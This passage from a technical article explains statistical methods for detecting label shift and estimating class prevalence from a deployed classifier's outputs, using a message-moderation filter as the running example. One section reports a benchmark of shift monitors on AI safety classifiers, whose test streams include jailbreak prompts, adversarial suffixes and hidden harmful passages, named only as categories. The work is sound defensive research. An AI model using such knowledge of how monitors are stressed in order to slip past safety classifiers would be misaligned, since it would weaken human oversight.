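q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(y) · p(x|y) / p(x) = Σ [q(y)/p(y)] · p(y|x)

Both sums run over the classes. The first step holds because label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, and the second is Bayes' rule. The reference data give p(y), and the classifier's score estimates p(y|x), so the only unknown is the new prevalence, q(y). The score has to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the messages with a score of 0.7 are harmful.

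Suppose the operator wants to detect whether the harmful share doubles from 10% to 20%. The weights are 0.20/0.10 = 2 for harmful and 0.80/0.90 = 0.889 for harmless. A message with a score of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 2 × 0.9 + 0.889 × 0.1 = 1.89, which is evidence for the change. A message with a score of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.91, which is weak evidence against it. If the operator has only hard labels, the filter's precision replaces the score, and the ratio is 1.63 for every flagged message and 0.90 for every unflagged one.

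The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum") multiplies these ratios together, but restarts from 1 whenever the product falls below 1:

R_t = max(1, R_(t−1)) · ratio_t

The CUSUM procedure keeps a running measure, R, of the evidence that the distribution has changed. For each new case, it multiplies the larger of 1 and R_(t−1) by the case's likelihood ratio, which is its probability after the change divided by its probability before. It raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold. Taking the maximum restarts the calculation from 1 whenever R falls below 1, which prevents a long quiet period from outweighing new evidence. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses 1 + R_(t−1) instead of the maximum. In both procedures, a higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of cases before an alarm when nothing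 has changed. For a daily test at the 5% level, it is 20 days.

Evans and G'Sell tried this on data from 5,720 children with fever in Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. They simulated an outbreak by resampling patients so that this share jumped to 68%. With an average of 1,000 patients between false alarms, CUSUM detected the outbreak after about 14 patients using their true dengue status, 25 using a rapid antigen test, and 30 to 32 using a classifier's scores. Using the classifier's hard labels took at least 37 patients, because thresholding the scores discards information.

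The operator rarely knows the new prevalence in advance, so Evans and G'Sell average the evidence over a range of possible values. In the dengue test, averaging over a range of 60% to 80% worked as well as using the exact prevalence.

The method is fast because it tests only for label shift, and it can fail when label shift doesn't hold. In a simulation where prevalence rose from 40% to 70%, it took 29 cases to detect the change under label shift. It took 541 when the inputs within each class also changed so much that the classes' typical values switched order. Since false alarms came every 500 cases on average, the method had effectively failed to detect that change. A general test on the same classifier's scores took 177 cases.

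### Testing by betting

In a betting test, the operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new observation against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bets must be fair, so that if the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth never rises above 1. An alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1/α, for example 20 for α = 0.05.

If nothing has changed, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). Take α = 0.05, which gives a threshold of 20. If wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a player who stopped there would have an expected wealth of more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, the starting amount, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit applies to the whole stream, so the operator can check after every message without correcting for repeated tests.

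The likelihood ratios for the filter's hard labels are already fair bets. In normal traffic they average 0.135 × 1.63 + 0.865 × 0.90 = 1. If 22 of the first 100 messages are flagged, as expected when the harmful share has doubled, wealth grows to about 14. If 14 are flagged, it shrinks to about 0.13.

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives the expected time to an alarm as approximately ln(1/α) divided by the average growth in log-wealth per observation. If the harmful share doubles, this is about 112 messages with predicted labels and 67 with true labels. Choi's own test uses true labels as they arrive to check a label-shift correction that the operator chose beforehand. An alarm in that test supports the correction but does not measure the size of the shift.

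Bets can also use scores. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, bet on a classifier's entropy, which is high when the classifier is unsure. They convert each new entropy to u, the share of reference entropies below it. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They then multiply wealth by

1 + ε · (u − 0.5)

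where ε, between −2 and 2, sets the size and direction of the bet. With ε = 1, a value of u = 0.9 multiplies wealth by 1.4, and u = 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. They can adjust ε using past observations, but must fix it before they see the next one.

A single betting process is slow to detect late changes. After 10,000 normal messages, the filter's wealth would be so low that it would need about 8,800 messages after the change to get back to 1. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new betting process at every time step. The operator then monitors either the total wealth of all the processes, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, or the largest wealth among them, as in CUSUM.

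A threshold of A now guarantees an average run length of at least A, so false alarms will eventually happen. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the probability of any false alarm often means a longer detection delay. At 500 messages a day, a threshold of 15,000 would give the filter an average of at least 30 days between false alarms. It would still detect a doubling of the harmful share after roughly 360 messages, less than a day's traffic.

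**Estimating normal behaviour.** A fair bet requires knowing the normal average, which in practice is estimated from a sample. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that the average run length guarantee holds as this sample grows, and they find good control with as few as 30 cases. Their method also learns from past data which kind of change to bet on. A later test in this section shows that estimation error can still matter.

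A stream's own past can be a poor reference. In an experiment in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), a betting test of whether the stream's distribution was constant missed a harmful shift that had been present from the start.

In *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) combine a few true labels with many unlabelled cases. At each step they fit a model to a fresh labelled batch and use it to predict labels for a larger unlabelled batch. They do the same with simulated batches drawn from the reference distribution. They bet that a summary of the real batch's predictions will be higher than the average over all batches. Inaccurate predictions make the test less sensitive but do not cause extra false alarms.

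The alarm can be attributed to a change in p(y) only if p(x|y) has stayed the same (label shift), or to a change in p(y|x) if p(x) has stayed the same instead (concept shift). Without either assumption, it shows only that the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. The operator also needs new true labels at every step, so for the filter, moderators would have to keep labelling randomly chosen messages. If the simulated batches come from an inexact copy of the reference distribution, the false alarm probability can rise by up to the total variation distance between the true and approximate distributions of all the data so far.

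On Li's streams, a betting test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged cases. It detected a subtle change in the scoring model in 97% of streams on one dataset and 83% on the other. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that Li calibrated on 60 unchanged streams, also raised few false alarms, but it detected the change in only 8% and 40% of streams, respectively. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

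### Seasons and bursts

These calculations assume that normal traffic has a constant distribution and that messages are independent. Real traffic often breaks both assumptions.

Suppose the flagged share is normally 12.5% on weekdays and 16% at weekends, which averages 13.5% over the week. A daily chi-squared test against a reference that mixes weekdays and weekends would raise a false alarm on about three weekend days in ten, or on nearly all of them if traffic were higher. Comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays avoids this, as does using a window of exactly one week. If the share also follows an annual pattern, the reference has to cover the same season.

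Messages that arrive in bursts carry less information than the same number of independent messages. A 5% test would give false alarms 17% of the time if every message arrived twice, and 54% of the time if every message arrived ten times. Betting tests have the same problem, because each bet has to be fair given everything that came before. A spammer who posts one flagged text ten times multiplies the filter's wealth by 1.63¹⁰, or about 130, which takes it from 1 to well past the threshold of 20. Removing duplicates or sampling one message per sender reduces the problem.

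A false alarm rate measured on independent synthetic cases may underestimate the rate on a real platform, where successive cases can be correlated. *CaDrift* (2026) reports that popular generators of synthetic data streams produce no such correlation. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) adds seasonal and autoregressive components, in which each value depends partly on earlier ones, and a standard test then finds clear correlation.

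### A sliding-window monitor for safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested output monitoring on four classifiers much like the message filter. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters.

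Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards
- harmful prompts with computer-optimised suffixes

With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 runs.

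The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. To account for repeated testing, Leong recorded the highest value the statistic reached in each of 50 streams without a shift, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. This threshold takes into account the overlap between windows and the length of the stream, but gives no guarantee for longer streams.

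The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift triggered no alarm, a criterion Leong calls control-validated detection. All 106 failures were false alarms, either before the shift or in the matching stream, and every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm. False alarm rates ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates are rough because each threshold depends on the few highest values from 50 streams, and some calibration prompts were also in the matching streams.

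The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200, but the shorter window gave slightly more false alarms. The delay also depended on the classifier, so a setting that works for one may not suit another. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, but optimised suffixes took longer to detect with DeBERTa.

Mixed traffic raised the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4% in an experiment by Leong, which used DeBERTa to score 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The experiment left out prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which included 62% of the creative writing. An operator could not leave these out, so they would need to calibrate the monitor on all of the platform's traffic.

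Leong also compared the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor with a betting test. When both used the same 500 reference scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor was faster, taking 27.5 prompts on average against 35.7 for the betting test. Estimating the normal average from 500 scores raised the betting test's false alarm rate from at most 0.8% to between 1.0% and 4.5%, depending on the classifier.

CUSUM looked better for small, lasting changes. In a simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor reliably detected a shift only when it affected at least 20% of prompts, while CUSUM could detect one affecting 4%, after about 930 prompts. But CUSUM's false alarm rate was 100% in one run of the mixed-traffic experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

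Leong recommends a rolling reference for traffic that changes harmlessly over time, even though this makes slow changes harder to detect. For highly correlated traffic, Leong suggests sampling at session boundaries, which may reduce the dependence but is not guaranteed to remove it.

Leong warns that the benchmark measures whether a monitor detects changed scores, not whether it detects lost accuracy. The share of harmful prompts rose from zero in the reference set to nearly 100% in the shifted set, so even a classifier that still recognised every harmful prompt would have triggered the alarm. The monitor also detected the set of long texts, but mostly because their harmless text differed from the reference. The software had kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, so 200 of the 300 reached the classifiers without their harmful passage.

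## Recovering true class proportions from predictions

An alarm shows that a classifier's output has changed, but not how common each class has become. Suppose the message filter flags 17% of this week's messages instead of the usual 13.5%. If the operator knows the filter's error rates, and they have not changed, simple algebra gives a harmful share of about 14.1%, rather than 17%.

Researchers call this task quantification, or prevalence estimation. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) describes two research communities that have worked on it largely unaware of each other. The "label shift" community wants to adapt a classifier to new class proportions, while the "quantification" community wants the proportions themselves. The correction predates both communities, which now trace it to work by Gart and Buck in 1966. Epidemiologists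 needed it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lipton and colleagues learned of this earlier work only after submitting their own version.

### Why the flagged share is not the prevalence

The simplest estimate, "classify and count", counts the predicted labels as if they were all correct. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) notes that it tends to give poor results unless the classifier is perfect. It can still be right if missed cases and false alarms happen to cancel out. The filter misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so its errors cancel out only when a third of all messages are harmful.

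| Harmful share | Flagged share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 56% |

Counting also understates relative changes. When the flagged share rises by about a quarter, from 13.5% to 17%, the true harmful share has grown by about 40%, from 10% to 14.1%.

Averaging the scores instead of counting the labels also gives a wrong estimate. In the reference data, 66.7% of flagged messages and 1.2% of unflagged ones are harmful. If the filter uses these two figures as its scores, the average score this week is 0.17 × 0.667 + 0.83 × 0.012 = 12.3%. That is too low because the scores are still based on the old prevalence of 10%. Chow calls this a Catch-22 because accurate predictions require the new class proportions, which the predictions were meant to provide.

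### Inverting the confusion matrix

Label shift offers a way out, because it leaves the filter's sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged. The same holds for any number of classes, since a fixed classifier's prediction, ŷ, depends on the true class only through the input:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

The overall share of each predicted label is an average of these rates, weighted by the true class proportions:

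q(ŷ) = Σ q(ŷ|y) · q(y) = Σ p(ŷ|y) · q(y)

The sums run over the true classes. The operator can measure p(ŷ|y) on labelled reference data and q(ŷ) on the unlabelled window, which leaves only q(y) unknown. With K classes there are K such equations, and in matrix form they say that the predicted proportions equal the confusion matrix times the true proportions. For the filter:

0.17 = 0.90 · q(harmful) + 0.05 · q(harmless)
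0.83 = 0.10 · q(harmful) + 0.95 · q(harmless)

Since the two shares add up to one, this reduces to a single formula:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)
= (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.141

The numerator is the flagged share minus the share that would be flagged if no message were harmful. The denominator is how much the flagged share rises as the harmful share goes from zero to one.

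Lipton and colleagues call the general method black box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It estimates the ratios w(y) = q(y)/p(y), which here are 1.41 for harmful messages and 0.95 for harmless ones. These ratios can also serve as weights for retraining the classifier. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as the operator has measured its errors correctly.

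The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Label shift:** p(x|y) = q(x|y) for every class.
- **No new classes:** every class that occurs in deployment also occurs in the reference data.
- **An invertible confusion matrix:** no class's pattern of predictions is a weighted combination of the other classes' patterns. With two classes, this means that the sensitivity must differ from the false positive rate.

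Under these assumptions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the predicted proportions are unchanged if and only if the true proportions are unchanged:

q(ŷ) = p(ŷ) if and only if q(y) = p(y)

If the class proportions and error rates stay the same, the distribution of predicted labels must also stay the same. The converse requires the matrix to be invertible, so that two different sets of class proportions can't produce the same distribution of predictions. The theorem lets an operator test for changes in the true proportions using only predicted labels, but only if the operator already has reason to assume label shift.

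*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) shows that the correction works under a somewhat weaker assumption than full label shift. The inputs within a class may change as long as the distribution of the classifier's outputs within that class does not. If scammers switch from fake lotteries to fake parcel deliveries and the filter still catches 90% of their messages, the estimate remains valid.

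### How precise the estimate is

Lipton and colleagues bound the error for n labelled reference cases, m unlabelled window cases and k classes:

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

Here ŵ is the estimate of the ratios, C is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, whose entries are shares of all cases. The bound holds with high probability once n is large enough relative to 1/σ². The first term in the brackets comes from error in estimating the confusion matrix from limited labelled data, and it grows with the size of the shift. The second comes from error in estimating the predicted proportions from a limited window, and it grows with the number of classes.

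The factor 1/σ² multiplies both terms. The singular value σ measures the least the predictions can move when the class proportions change. If the classifier cannot tell two classes apart, σ is zero and the bound is infinite. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class, which is 0.1 at the filter's reference prevalence. The filter's σ is 0.089, while a much weaker filter, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 30%, has a σ of 0.039.

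The bound describes how errors scale, but its constant is too loose for calculating a margin of error. Vaz and colleagues derive an approximate variance for two classes. With sensitivity t, false positive rate f, flagged share s, prevalence π, and n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless messages in the labelled reference data, it is

variance ≈ [s(1 − s)/m + (1 − π)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ + π² · t(1 − t)/n₁] / (t − f)²

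The table applies this formula at a true prevalence of 14.1%, with a tenth of the reference messages harmful.

| Sensitivity, false positive rate | Labelled reference messages | Messages in window | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5% | 2,000 | 500 | ±4.1 |
| 90%, 5% | 2,000 | 50,000 | ±1.3 |
| 90%, 5% | 200 | 50,000 | ±3.9 |
| 60%, 30% | 2,000 | 500 | ±15.5 |
| 60%, 30% | 2,000 | 50,000 | ±7.0 |

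This week's estimate of 14.1% therefore represents a range of 10% to 18%. Collecting more traffic reduces the error until the amount of labelled data becomes the limit. Vaz and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every estimator, because the squared error cannot shrink faster than the smaller of the two samples, labelled or unlabelled, grows. The weaker filter would need about 14 times as many messages, labelled and unlabelled, to match the better one.

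The labelled data should be separate from the classifier's training set. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers from each class when the future proportions are unknown. For a rare class, this can be slightly inefficient. At a flagged share of 17%, a one-point error in the false positive rate moves the estimated prevalence by about one point, while the same error in the sensitivity moves it by only 0.17 points. Labelling extra harmless messages therefore improves the estimate more, and they are also easier to find.

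### The 2018 digit experiment

Lipton and colleagues tested detection on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split 60,000 images evenly into training, validation and test sets, then removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets. They trained a small neural network for five passes over the training data, used it to classify the validation and test images, and compared the two sets of outputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

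With nothing removed, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. With half the fives removed, the test on the classifier's outputs detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the images themselves, and nearly as often as a test that used the true labels. More training made the classifier better at detecting the shift, as the theory predicts.

The experiment showed early on that a classifier's outputs can work better than its raw inputs for detecting shift. But Lipton and colleagues created the shift by deleting images at random within one class, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold. The kernel method they used for comparison when estimating proportions could not handle more than about 8,000 images, a limit that reflects the methods of the time more than input monitoring in general.

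### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker used the full scores instead of hard labels in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). Their method escapes Chow's Catch-22 by going round the circle repeatedly. It starts from the reference proportions, uses them to correct each score, averages the corrected scores to get new proportions, and repeats:

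q₀(y) = p(y)
q_s(y|x) = [q_s(y)/p(y)] · p(y|x) / Σ_j [q_s(j)/p(j)] · p(j|x)
q_(s+1)(y) = average of q_s(y|x) over the window

The second line is Bayes' rule with the current guess at the new proportions, and the sum runs over all classes j. The procedure is a case of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which raises the likelihood of the observed data at each step.

With the filter's two scores of 66.7% and 1.2%, the first step gives 12.3%, the plain average from before. The next steps give 13.4%, 13.8% and 14.0%, and the estimate settles at 14.1%. When a classifier has only two outputs, the method gives the same answer as inverting the confusion matrix, but the two can differ when the classifier produces a full range of scores.

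Saerens and colleagues compared them on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on 1,000 cases in which the classes were equally common, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| True share of first class | Expectation-maximisation | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
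| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Expectation-maximisation was also closer on two of three medical datasets, while the confusion matrix did better on the third, liver disorders. The comparison was slightly unfair to the confusion matrix, because Saerens and colleagues measured it on the training set. A classifier makes fewer errors there than on new data, so the correction was probably too small, which would explain why the confusion-matrix estimates are biased towards 50%.

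The scores have to be calibrated, because any error in them affects every step. The confusion matrix method avoids this requirement by using the classifier's measured error rates instead of its scores. Neural networks are often overconfident, so operators usually recalibrate their scores on labelled data first. Both methods therefore need labels, either for the matrix or for the calibration.

### Robustness and newer estimators

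Real traffic never satisfies label shift exactly. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies what happens to the maximum likelihood estimate, which expectation-maximisation computes, when a fraction λ of the window comes from some unrelated distribution. With accurate scores, m cases and k classes, the estimate q̂ satisfies

c · ‖q̂ − q‖² ≤ λ + (k · log(m/k) + ξ) / m

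with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ). Here q is the true class proportions among the uncontaminated cases, the distance adds up the absolute errors over the classes, and c depends on how different the classes look. Only the amount of contamination matters, whatever the stray cases look like. But the tolerable amount shrinks as the window grows. For two classes, contamination starts to dominate the bound at about 2% in a window of 500 messages, and at about 0.04% in one of 50,000.

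Lecestre presents this as support for Saerens and colleagues' observation that expectation-maximisation is the more robust method. The result shows that expectation-maximisation is robust, but not that inverting the confusion matrix is less robust. If 1% of the filter's traffic were a new kind of message and the filter flagged all of it, the inversion would give 11% instead of 10%, also a modest error. The result is also purely theoretical. With the constants in Lecestre's proof, the guarantee for two classes rules nothing out until the window holds tens of millions of cases.

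Lecestre also finds that the scores are calibrated well enough for the method if each class occurs as often as its score implies among all cases with the same full set of scores, provided the scores also separate the classes. A filter that gave every message a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated at a reference prevalence of 10%, but its scores could not be used to detect a change in prevalence. With more than two classes, calibrating each class's score separately is a weaker condition, and Lecestre could not show that it is enough for the estimate to converge on the true proportions.

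Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, avoid the calibration requirement by sorting scores into bins. Their motivating example is an epidemic in which laboratories can sequence many virus samples but can test only a few for resistance to a drug. In their method, Precise Quantifier, the expected share of cases in bin b is

π · p(b|positive) + (1 − π) · p(b|negative)

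With two bins, this is the filter's formula for the flagged share. The method estimates the prevalence and the bin frequencies together by Bayesian inference, so its intervals reflect the uncertainty in both the labelled and unlabelled data. By default, it uses eight bins with equal numbers of labelled cases. Because these bins depend only on the ranking of the scores, adding a systematic bias to the scores did not make the estimates less accurate, although it did with bins of equal width.

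Igiraneza and colleagues compared the method with 11 others in simulations with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. When the classifier ranked a random positive case above a random negative one at least 86% of the time, the method gave the narrowest 90% intervals without missing the true proportion too often. It lost this advantage when the labelled sample was at most half the size of the window. It therefore suits an operator with 2,000 labelled messages and 500 new ones better than one with a month of traffic. Expectation-maximisation gave the second-narrowest intervals, and on several real datasets its central estimates were slightly closer to the true proportion than the method's.

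*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, which updates its estimate of the class proportions one case at a time. LEIP first counts the predicted labels of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the rest in order of confidence, corrects each score using the proportions counted so far, and adds the most likely label to the count. Finally, it corrects the scores of the whole window with the resulting proportions and counts the labels again.

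The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50 random label shifts per setting. The table gives mean squared errors (multiplied by 1,000) in the estimated ratios q(y)/p(y) for extreme shifts on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labelled validation images. Its confusion-matrix results come from a version of the method that dampens large corrections.

| Method | Original scores | Recalibrated scores (vector scaling) |
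|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 50.1 | not tested |
| Confusion matrix | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 0.8 |

Calibration mattered far more than the choice between LEIP and expectation-maximisation. With the original scores, the confusion-matrix method was clearly better than both. Zhang and colleagues describe LEIP as consistently better than expectation-maximisation, but on MNIST it was slightly worse after temperature scaling, a simpler form of recalibration.

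LEIP also has a weakness that is unlikely to show up with accurate image classifiers. Its final estimate is still a count of the most likely labels. If the message filter had only its two scores of 66.7% and 1.2%, LEIP would count every flagged message as harmful and return an uncorrected 17%. LEIP suits problems with few ambiguous cases, so it is a poor fit for a filter whose flags are wrong a third of the time.

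Nearly all these tests simulate label shift by resampling labelled data. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most estimators this way and have paid much less attention to covariate and concept shift. Researchers have begun to study broader assumptions. For example, *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends expectation-maximisation to numerical labels and analyses a kind of shift that includes both label shift and covariate shift.

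### Where the correction breaks down

**The matrix can be singular or nearly singular.** If a filter flagged 60% of harmful messages and 55% of harmless ones, the formula would divide by 0.05, multiplying every sampling error by 20. If the two rates were equal, it would divide by zero. With many classes, the usual cause is a rare class that the classifier never predicts, which leaves a row of zeros in the matrix. Lipton and colleagues suggest using average scores instead of hard labels, merging the affected classes, or making no correction when σ is too small.

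They also suggest that the matrix is normally invertible if the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. With four or more classes, this condition does not guarantee invertibility. Suppose a classifier sorts abusive messages into threats, slurs, scams and spam, and is right half the time for each. If it never confuses threats with slurs or scams with spam, and splits its errors on each class evenly between the two classes in the other pair, the matrix is not invertible.

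| | Threats | Slurs | Scams | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Predicted shares before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| True shares after | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted shares after | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The predictions do not change, even though threats and slurs have risen from half of the abuse to four fifths. An operator should therefore calculate σ instead of judging the matrix by eye.

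**Negative estimates.** If the filter flags only 4% of messages in a day, the formula gives a prevalence of −1.2%. Vaz and colleagues set negative estimates to zero and, with more classes, choose the nearest valid set of proportions. Expectation-maximisation cannot produce negative shares. A slightly negative estimate is no cause for concern, because the filter could easily flag 4% of 500 messages even if none were harmful. But it would be very unlikely to flag only 2% at the old false positive rate. In that case, replacing the estimate with zero would hide evidence that the rate had changed.

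When a class is absent from the reference data, the classifier has to give its members one of the old labels, and the correction then counts them as members of the old classes. Suppose advertisements, which the platform wants to count separately, come to make up 5% of messages, and the filter flags half of them. If the mix of other messages stays the same, the flagged share becomes 15.3% and the formula gives a harmful share of 12.1%, although the true share has fallen to 9.5%.

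**A stale confusion matrix.** The correction uses past error rates, which can change when the inputs within a class change. They can also change under covariate shift, which *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) describes as possible when the training data come from a different region than the new data. Suppose harmless new slang raises the filter's false positive rate from 5% to 8.9%, while the harmful share stays at 10%. The filter flags 17% of messages, and the formula again gives a prevalence of 14.1%. The flagged share is the same in both cases, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a fresh sample of labelled messages, to tell a rise in abuse from a rise in false alarms.

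## What a changed label distribution says about the population and the model

Suppose the message filter's flagged share rises from 13.5% to 30.5%. In a window of 500 messages that is 85 more flags than usual, far too many to be chance. Harmful messages may have gone from 10% to 30% of traffic while the filter works as well as before. Or the harmful share may still be 10%, while the filter now flags 23.9% of harmless messages instead of 5%, perhaps because of new slang:

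0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.305
0.90 × 0.10 + 0.239 × 0.90 = 0.305

| Per 1,000 messages | Prevalence rises | False positive rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 270 | 90 |
| Harmless and flagged | 35 | 215 |
| Flagged share | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Precision | 88.5% | 29.5% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 77.5% |
| Prevalence from the correction formula | 30% | 30% |

The correction formula uses the old error rates, so if only the false positive rate has risen, its estimate is three times the true prevalence. Both may also have risen, since a prevalence of 20% with a false positive rate of 15.6% would produce the same label distribution. The platform needs more moderators if prevalence has risen, and a repaired filter if the false positive rate has.

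### Six causes

**A changed population.** Meta, which owns Facebook, estimates how common each kind of banned content is by labelling samples. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026 "due to real world events". A change in method may also explain part of the rise, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced in March that the next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence.

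A change in the referral or sampling process can shift the label distribution. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the number of patients had fallen from 10,159 to 6,634. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise came from an increase in alerts, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts could reflect sicker patients, more false alarms or both.

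**Altered inputs.** Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The system would have called back 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one.

A pipeline fault can change the label distribution. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what Meta calls "a very brief period". If a bug doubled the message filter's false positive rate to 10%, the flagged share would rise to 18%, and the correction formula would give a prevalence of 15.3%.

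A new model version or threshold can change the label distribution. Kelly and colleagues ran the system at two London screening services without letting it influence care. In the first two weeks it would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, so they raised the threshold. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

**A changed labelling rule or process** changes the true labels but not a fixed model's predictions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes higher measured rates of nudity, violence and bullying largely to new reviewer training and workflows. Meta gave the same reason the following quarter, when the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

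### How delayed labels separate the causes

When true labels for a random sample arrive, the operator can estimate both the prevalence and the error rates. In the 30.5% example, 100 random messages should contain about 30 harmful ones if prevalence has risen and about 10 if it hasn't. With a sample of that size, the operator would pick the right explanation more than 99% of the time.

| Cause | What true labels show | A further check |
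|---|---|---|
| Changed population | Higher harmful share, often with the same error rates | Does the rise appear within each forum or user group? |
| Changed sampling | Higher harmful share overall | Is the share unchanged within each source? |
| Altered inputs | Same harmful share, different error rates | Does the change affect one device, language or client? |
| Pipeline fault | Same harmful share, different error rates | Did it start with a software release? |
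| New model or threshold | Same harmful share, different error rates | Does the old model, run on the new messages, flag 13.5%? |
| Changed labelling | Different harmful share, same flagged share | Do old messages get different labels under the new process? |

Several of these checks need no labels. For example, Kelly and colleagues calculated what the callback rate in the later weeks would have been under the old threshold, which separates the effect of changing the threshold from changes in the women screened.

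The high initial rates were harder to explain. The thresholds were set on images from around 2016, but the system was deployed in 2023. In between, services had bought newer machines and human readers had become more specific. The mix of cases also varied during the trial. Once the cancers detected at that screening were known, the system was found to rank breasts with and without cancer as well as it had in the earlier data. This pointed to a badly placed threshold, although the study could not determine how much each change had contributed.

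Labels also have to be matched to predictions by the date of the case. If moderators take two weeks to reach a verdict, the verdicts that arrive today should be compared with the predictions from two weeks ago. Comparing them with today's flags could make a real rise in abuse look like a fault in the filter.

When an outcome takes too long to observe, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest monitoring one that can be observed sooner, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. They accept a weaker link between the two outcomes than a drug trial would require, because a false alarm does less harm in monitoring.

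### Reading true and predicted labels together

With a random sample of true labels, the operator can test both distributions for a change. There are four possible results.

| True labels | Predicted labels | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | A different population or sample | Whether the error rates changed too |
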